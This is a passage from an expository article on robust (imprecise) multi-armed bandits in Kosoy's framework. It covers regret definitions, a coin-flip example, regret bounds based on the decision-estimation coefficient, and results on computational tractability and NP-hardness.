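Kosoy has since written that she is not sure the update rule was necessary. She thinks a good rule is nice to have, but good learning algorithms seem more important in practice. In her later work, she looks for algorithms that do well by the standard of the original plan, whether or not they update a set of a-measures.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced the basic setting, which Kosoy and her co-authors now call *robust bandits*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options called arms. In the robust version, a hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. At the start, an adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis. In every round, the learner picks an arm, and the adversary picks any distribution the true hypothesis allows for that arm. The learner then sees an outcome drawn from this distribution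 and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that a learner who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee with a single arm. The regret after T rounds is

R_T = T × V* − expected total reward.

The benchmark assumes knowledge of the hypothesis but not of what the adversary will choose. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward is eventually at least about V*.

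The coin example takes this form if each round is a new flip and the arms are the four policies. Suppose the learner considers three hypotheses. Under the first, every round is COPY, so V* is 1. Under the second, every round is REVERSE HEADS, so V* is 0.75. Under the third, each round can be either environment, so V* is 0.5. If the environment is always COPY, the first and third hypotheses are both true, and a learner with low regret on all three will average close to 1. Appel and Kosoy (2025) show in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that, in general, a learner with low regret on every hypothesis does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis permits.

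This version has no off-history constant because the learner chooses its answers for heads and tails together, before the flip. The learner still plans over whole policies, but only one round at a time. It doesn't need constants between rounds either, because the adversary can choose afresh each round under any given hypothesis, which makes the set of possible environments rectangular from one round to the next.

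With only four arms, the learner can use Exp3, a standard algorithm that plays an arm more often if it has given high rewards. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of T, so after 10,000 rounds the average regret per round is roughly a constant divided by 100. But regret also grows with the square root of the number of arms. If each round consisted of ten flips, there would be one arm for every policy in the last row of the earlier table, which is too many for Exp3 to be useful.

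### Regret bounds that don't count policies

A learner facing a huge number of arms needs hypotheses with some structure, so that what it sees after playing one arm tells it about others. In the linear version of the problem, a hypothesis is a vector that, for each arm, fixes a set of linear equations that the outcome probabilities must satisfy. Kosoy gave an algorithm based on a method called upper confidence bounds, which prefers the arm with the most optimistic plausible value. If the arm disappoints, the learner has at least found out something useful. As Appel and Kosoy restate her result, the regret is at most of order

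Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(WT),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of equations. The other two numbers describe the geometry of the problem: s measures the angle at which the equations cut the set of all distributions, and R is a kind of condition number. The number of arms doesn't appear. Appel and Kosoy improve Z² to Z, which matches the dependence on dimension in the ordinary linear problem.

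Their method works for many other classes of hypotheses. The learner keeps an estimate of the outcomes each action leads to, and chooses actions at random in a way that limits the damage if a different hypothesis is true. A hypothesis that would produce clearly different outcomes is less of a worry, because the learner would soon notice. The *decision-estimation coefficient*, dec_ε, measures how much the learner might still lose per round to hypotheses that it cannot easily distinguish from its estimate. Here ε sets how close a hypothesis must be to count as hard to distinguish. Regret is then at most

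2T × dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where β limits the total error of the estimates, α limits how far they overstate the rewards in total, and δ is the probability that either limit fails.

This bound differs from the one for single distributions in two ways. First, its measure of error is asymmetric. In the coin example, the hypothesis that allows either environment also allows anything COPY produces, so observations from COPY never count against it, but observations from REVERSE HEADS do count against COPY. Second, the bound has a separate term α. Suppose that under the true hypothesis an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, its actual average is 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is compatible with the hypothesis, so it counts as accurate, but it is too optimistic.

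Appel and Kosoy's estimator for a finite class of hypotheses works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor who gains wealth when the market's estimate conflicts with that hypothesis and the outcomes support it. Another bettor gains wealth when rewards fall short of the estimate. The learner updates by moving wealth between bettors after every outcome, and this update depends only on what the learner predicted and saw, not on what it would have done off the observed history.

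The same framework covers problems with many steps if one treats a policy for a whole episode as a single action. For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy prove that some algorithm has regret of order H√(S³AT) after T episodes, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3), which grows faster with T. In these problems nature chooses separately at every step, so they lack the correlation between branches that makes the coin example difficult.

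### Can anyone run these algorithms?

The bounds of 2024 and 2025 cover how much data a learner needs, but not how much computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a linear case in which a learner can choose its arms in polynomial time and still has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. In this case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball in Euclidean space, the reward is linear, and a hypothesis consists of linear equations relating the average outcome to the arm. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, whose best possible rate is √T.

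The learner keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of arm and outcome it has learned to expect. For each arm, it finds the outcome that minimises the reward plus a penalty for unfamiliarity, then plays the arm with the highest minimum. It keeps playing that arm until the average outcome differs enough from what it expected, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a certain determinant, so only about log T enlargements can occur in T rounds. A simpler version, which plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds before reconsidering, has regret of order T^(2/3).

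Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape when there are finitely many outcomes and the hypotheses concern their probabilities. Another is to let the arms form a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. An agent facing either problem cannot, in general, work out the policy that was optimal at the outset, so it cannot assume that policy off the observed history. Help with planning would not always be enough, since Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.
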